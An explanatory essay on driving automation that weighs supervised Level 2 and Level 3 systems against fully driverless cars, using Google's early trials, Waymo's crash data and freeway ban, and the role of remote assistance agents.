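The drivers loved the technology. One woman found she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. A man who had scoffed at the idea because he enjoyed driving his sports car was happy to let the car drive his commute. But the cameras also recorded people not watching the road, including one who turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. Google concluded that people trust the technology very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to switch between driving and being driven.

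Later accounts are more dramatic. According to Reuters' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*, John Krafcik, who took over the project in 2015, told reporters in 2017 that users had napped, put on makeup and fiddled with their phones at up to 56 mph. Matousek's *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system* reports that the company gave up in 2013 because an employee fell asleep at the wheel, though the 2015 account mentions no sleeping driver.

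None of these accounts gives the number of volunteers or how often they failed to step in when needed. The trial therefore shows that some people broke a signed promise within weeks, but not how dangerous that was. The result is still striking because their employer was filming them, and a private owner has much less reason to follow the rules.

Google considered adding features to keep drivers engaged, but its tests led it to aim for a car that never needs a person to step in. The 2015 account cites a government study published that August, in which some people took up to 17 seconds to respond to an alert and take control. In that time, a car at 65 mph travels almost 500 metres. Besides safety, Waymo wanted to serve people who can't drive, which a car that needs a backup driver can't do. But it gave up a motorway system that Krafcik said the company had once seen as a quick way to get on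 the market.

### The argument against taking turns

The engineer Hod Lipson and the writer Melba Kurman make a general case for Google's decision in *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*, an extract from their book published in Nautilus. They accept that people and machines can work well together when each has clear and constant duties, as a surgeon and a robotic arm do. But the duties keep shifting in a car that drives for a while and then hands back control. They compare this to "split responsibility", which naval officers learn to avoid, where two people share a vital task and each neglects it because they assume the other will do it. Many of Volvo's test-track drivers made this mistake even while looking at the road.

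Lipson and Kurman also suspect that carmakers prefer gradual steps because gradual change keeps them in charge of the industry for longer. That may be true, but it has no bearing on whether gradual steps are safe.

Some of their evidence comes from a test-track study at Virginia Tech. When the car kept itself in its lane, seven of the 12 drivers watched a DVD at some point and three read. But the researchers had supplied the reading material, asked people to imagine they were on a long trip, and given each driver a passenger who was watching a DVD for his "homework". With those temptations to look away, the drivers probably behaved worse than people do on the way to work.

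The larger weakness is that a carmaker can't choose a driverless car over a supervised one until somebody has built a driverless car that works. Until then, the alternative to supervised driving is ordinary driving. The insurers' comparison of BMWs and Nissans found that cars with Level 2 crashed about as often as similar cars without it, so skipping Level 2 might have prevented individual crashes like the one in San Antonio without changing the total number of crashes much.

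Google dropped the idea of using ordinary motorists as backups, but it still relied on safety drivers while testing its cars. In June 2018, one of them appeared to doze off alone in a Waymo minivan after about an hour on the road, according to Quartz's *Waymo’s self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*. He touched the accelerator, which switched off the automation, and slept through the bell that signaled he was now driving. The minivan hit the barrier in the middle of the freeway.

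### The case for going step by step

A supervised car is useful almost anywhere its owner goes, but Waymo's driverless taxis operated in 13 areas of the United States in November 2026 (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Someone in a small town who finds long drives exhausting can buy a supervised car now, but might wait decades for a driverless taxi.

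Introducing automation gradually also brings its price down. Carmakers usually put new technology into expensive models first and move it into cheaper ones as they make more of it, as they did with antilock brakes and reversing cameras. Supervised automation has spread this way in China, where most new cars now have it. Automatic emergency braking also got cheaper this way, and it helps even drivers who never use automated steering.

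The third benefit is data. Customers drive on far more roads than any test fleet, and each time one of them takes over, the maker may learn about a situation its software handles badly. However, the maker can collect some of this data without a supervisor, by running the software in the background while the owner drives and recording where it would have acted differently. This doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted to the software's choice, but nobody's life depends on the owner noticing a mistake.

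Despite these benefits, a carmaker still has to decide when to stop relying on the driver. The reliability calculation suggests that it can stop once the car would crash less often than a person driving by hand, even if the driver caught none of the car's failures. Under the gradual approach, though, a maker may never have to show that its car meets this standard. It can keep selling new features with the instruction to watch the road, while drivers get steadily worse at following it.

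### Why carmakers backed out of Level 3

Mercedes paused its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in January 2026, and BMW is dropping its own eyes-off option. Press reports at the time attributed Mercedes' decision to weak demand and high costs, which have little to do with whether drivers could take over.

The narrow operating limits are enough to explain weak demand. The American version of Drive Pilot worked only in slow motorway traffic, in daylight and good weather, and the faster German version worked only up to 95 km/h. American owners could not use it on a clear road to work, or in evening traffic when it was raining or dark. A supervised system in the same car would steer at full motorway speed in most conditions. It would also leave the driver legally responsible, which costs the maker less than Level 3 might.

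So the retreat is weak evidence that drivers can't manage the handover. Drive Pilot might have sold badly even if its owners had answered every takeover request perfectly. But the two problems are connected, because part of the cost of Level 3 comes from giving drivers enough time to take over. The faster a car goes, the further ahead its sensors must identify an obstacle to give the driver the same notice.

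In place of Level 3, these makers are offering more Level 2, including systems that drive from one address to another under supervision. Lipson and Kurman wanted the industry to go straight from supervised cars to driverless ones. Mercedes and BMW have instead gone back from Level 3, which let drivers read, to Level 2, which requires them to watch the road. This takes away the benefit many owners wanted and leaves them supervising the car, which people do badly.

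China is moving towards Level 3 as Germany's carmakers leave it. In the United States, Tesla has promised a system for 2027 and General Motors has promised one for 2028, but neither has delivered yet, and Tesla has missed earlier dates for the same promise.

GM refuses to call its system Level 3, but whether it skips that stage depends on how the system works. If the car sometimes needs a person to take over to keep it safe, that person is a backup driver. If it can always bring itself to a safe stop within its limits when nobody responds, it meets SAE's definition of Level 4. A maker that has already paid for reliable emergency braking and a safe automatic stop has most of what Level 4 requires, which makes Level 3 the easiest stage to argue for skipping.

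### Driving without a backup

Waymo is the best test of the alternative because its taxis carry no driver. In September 2026, Waymo (2026) published a comparison covering 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The company also gives its estimates of the number of crashes avoided, from which one can work out roughly how many its cars were in:

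| Type of crash | Reduction | Expected with human drivers | With Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | About 1,025 | About 185 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | About 435 | About 78 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | About 94 | About 7 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | About 58 | About 3 |

The overall injury figure is based on plenty of crashes, but the figure for serious injuries is based on about three, so a few more would noticeably change it.

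Waymo produced these numbers itself, but an outside check found a similar pattern. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes per mile was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places over the same period, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The results varied by city, with a crash rate 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

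*Rise of the machines*, the study's abstract, also reports that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, which counts against the suspicion that Waymo's cars avoid hitting the vehicle ahead by braking too abruptly for the one behind to stop. The researchers warn that the results apply only to the vehicles they studied.

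This comparison doesn't directly address a carmaker's choice between stages, because the human drivers include drunk people and people in old cars without automatic emergency braking. Neither analysis compares Waymo with a sober person in a new car, or with the same person supervising Level 2. Still, a reduction of around 80% is far larger than any researchers have found for supervised automation, and it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert.

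Waymo's comparison with human drivers is also a poor guide to freeways, where the company had trouble. In the version online in March, the human crash rates were for surface streets.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a section of US Route 101 that was closed for roadworks near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front to slow it down. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including three outside California.

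The company had already paused them once, in May, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen intrusions into closed freeway work zones. It calls the latest episodes "largely isolated incidents" and points out that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on Route 101. The DMV sees a recurring fault that earlier fixes didn't correct. Before it lets the cars back, it wants evidence that they can reliably detect and respond to roadworks and emergency vehicles. It has set no date for their return.

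The crash record and the ban don't contradict each other. A car that drives through a road closure without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash count, even if only luck kept the road crew safe. A fleet can therefore have an excellent average record and still handle a particular situation dangerously. Every car shares that flaw because they all run the same software.

A backup driver would probably have helped on some of those occasions, because cones and police cars are easy to see for anyone who is looking. But the Philadelphia crash also happened in roadworks, with a driver in the seat. The ban shows another advantage of making one company responsible, which is that a regulator can take a whole fleet off the freeway at once, while nobody can do that to a few hundred thousand inattentive owners. However, Potter also reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists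 behind the wheel, which means the company has gone back to human backups to fix the fault.

### The backup in a control room

Driverless cars still get help from people in offices. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask what these people do. Most answered that their remote staff advise the car but can't drive it. For example, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that staff at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can give a truck information about something like an unusual road closure. The truck acts on this information only if it can find a safe way to do so, and it pulls over safely if nobody answers.

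Waymo's staff also help on request. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a free, qualified agent. The agent may confirm what the car is looking at or suggest a path round an obstacle, which the car can reject. The agent is then available to other cars. In Santa Monica, a Waymo hit a child, causing minor injuries. An agent in Michigan had no part in the braking but, according to NTSB investigators, called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb.

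The companies differ on whether remote staff may ever move a car themselves:

| Company | Direct control of the car | Usual shift | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Can prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph; never used outside training as of February | About 9 hours | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) |
| Tesla | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph | 7.5 hours of active work | Not disclosed |
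| Aurora | None | 12 hours | Not disclosed |

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the answers, treats these delays as a serious danger. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe, but acknowledges that no research or federal standard has set a limit for remote advice. The time a person takes to think matters more. Waymo says the whole exchange, from question to answer, takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and a car at 65 mph covers 29 metres every second. No remote agent could have saved the driver on the motorway trip. Waymo accepts this and leaves all collision avoidance to the car.

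Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The number of cars in service per agent is lower because not all the cars are on the road at once, and the company treats the exact ratio as confidential. Its weekly figures give a better idea of the workload. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and in that time the cars gave over 400,000 rides, or about 34 for each hour an agent works.

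An agent would give an answer about every 18 minutes if one ride in ten needed one, but would have less than two minutes for each if every ride did. Nobody outside the companies knows which is closer to the truth, because all seven refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff intervene. Waymo argues that the number of requests is misleading because its cars resolve the vast majority by themselves before an agent replies, which is a reason to publish both the number of requests and the number the cars resolve themselves.

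One of those replies was wrong. On the morning of 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car stopped, as the law requires, and sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed it, and nobody was hurt, according to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

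A month earlier, Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars for a software update because they kept passing school buses. This time the car stopped correctly, but drove on after the human backup gave it a wrong answer. The companies had all assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But a car that requests help because its software is uncertain will have difficulty detecting a wrong answer.

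Waymo holds the agent responsible internally for the "No". In its letter to Markey, the company describes "instant decertification for mistakes", followed by retraining before the agent can return to live work. But it can hardly blame her publicly for the driving, since it insists that its software does all of it. NTSB investigators haven't yet determined the cause, and Markey's staff found no federal standards for the agents' job. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, under contractors that Waymo supervises, though only agents in the United States handle collisions and other complex events. An agent abroad who gives a wrong answer could easily become the moral crumple zone of a system whose makers wrote the question, chose the camera view and set the staffing.

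Bainbridge's problem only partly applies in the control room. Waymo and Tesla don't ask their agents to watch a car that is driving well, so agents don't have to stay attentive through half an hour of monitoring. The car can usually wait for an answer, and the employer can test agents, limit their shifts and ban phones from the room.

In other ways the agent is worse off than the driver on the motorway, who had at least been sitting in the traffic. By design, the agent first sees the scene when she joins it through the car's cameras, and she then has seconds to judge it. If most questions are resolved before she replies, she may also learn that her answers seldom matter, much as Level 2 drivers learn that their attention seldom does.

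A remote operator also can't help when the car doesn't detect its own mistake. If a car drives into a closed lane because it hasn't recognised the closure, it won't request help, so nobody in the control room will be watching it.
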